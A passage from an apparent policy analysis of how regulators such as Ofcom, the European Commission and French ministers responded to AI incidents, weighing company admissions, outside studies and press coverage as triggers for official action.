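Official responses also tended to follow a company's admission. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident two days before Regnier commented on it, and the AI Office's formal requests apparently concern incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute the attempts on Canada's national archive to anyone, and no comparable official action seems to have followed. This pattern may exist because officials prefer undisputed facts, or equally because the admitted incidents were the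 most serious.

Officials acted before they had precise numbers. Ofcom opened its case ten days before CCDH published its estimate, and French ministers acted three days before AI Forensics published. They also did not need to know why the system had behaved as it did. A causal explanation may matter more at the end of a case, when a regulator has to decide what a company should change.

Press coverage preceded nearly all of these steps, so it could explain much of the official reaction even if the studies had no influence. The Commission opened its Grok case four days after CCDH's report, but had ordered X to preserve documents two weeks before the report. Bonta's announcement is better evidence of the studies' influence than the timing is, because it repeats a study's findings. The decisions that Ofcom and the Commission eventually publish may show whether they also relied on outside work.
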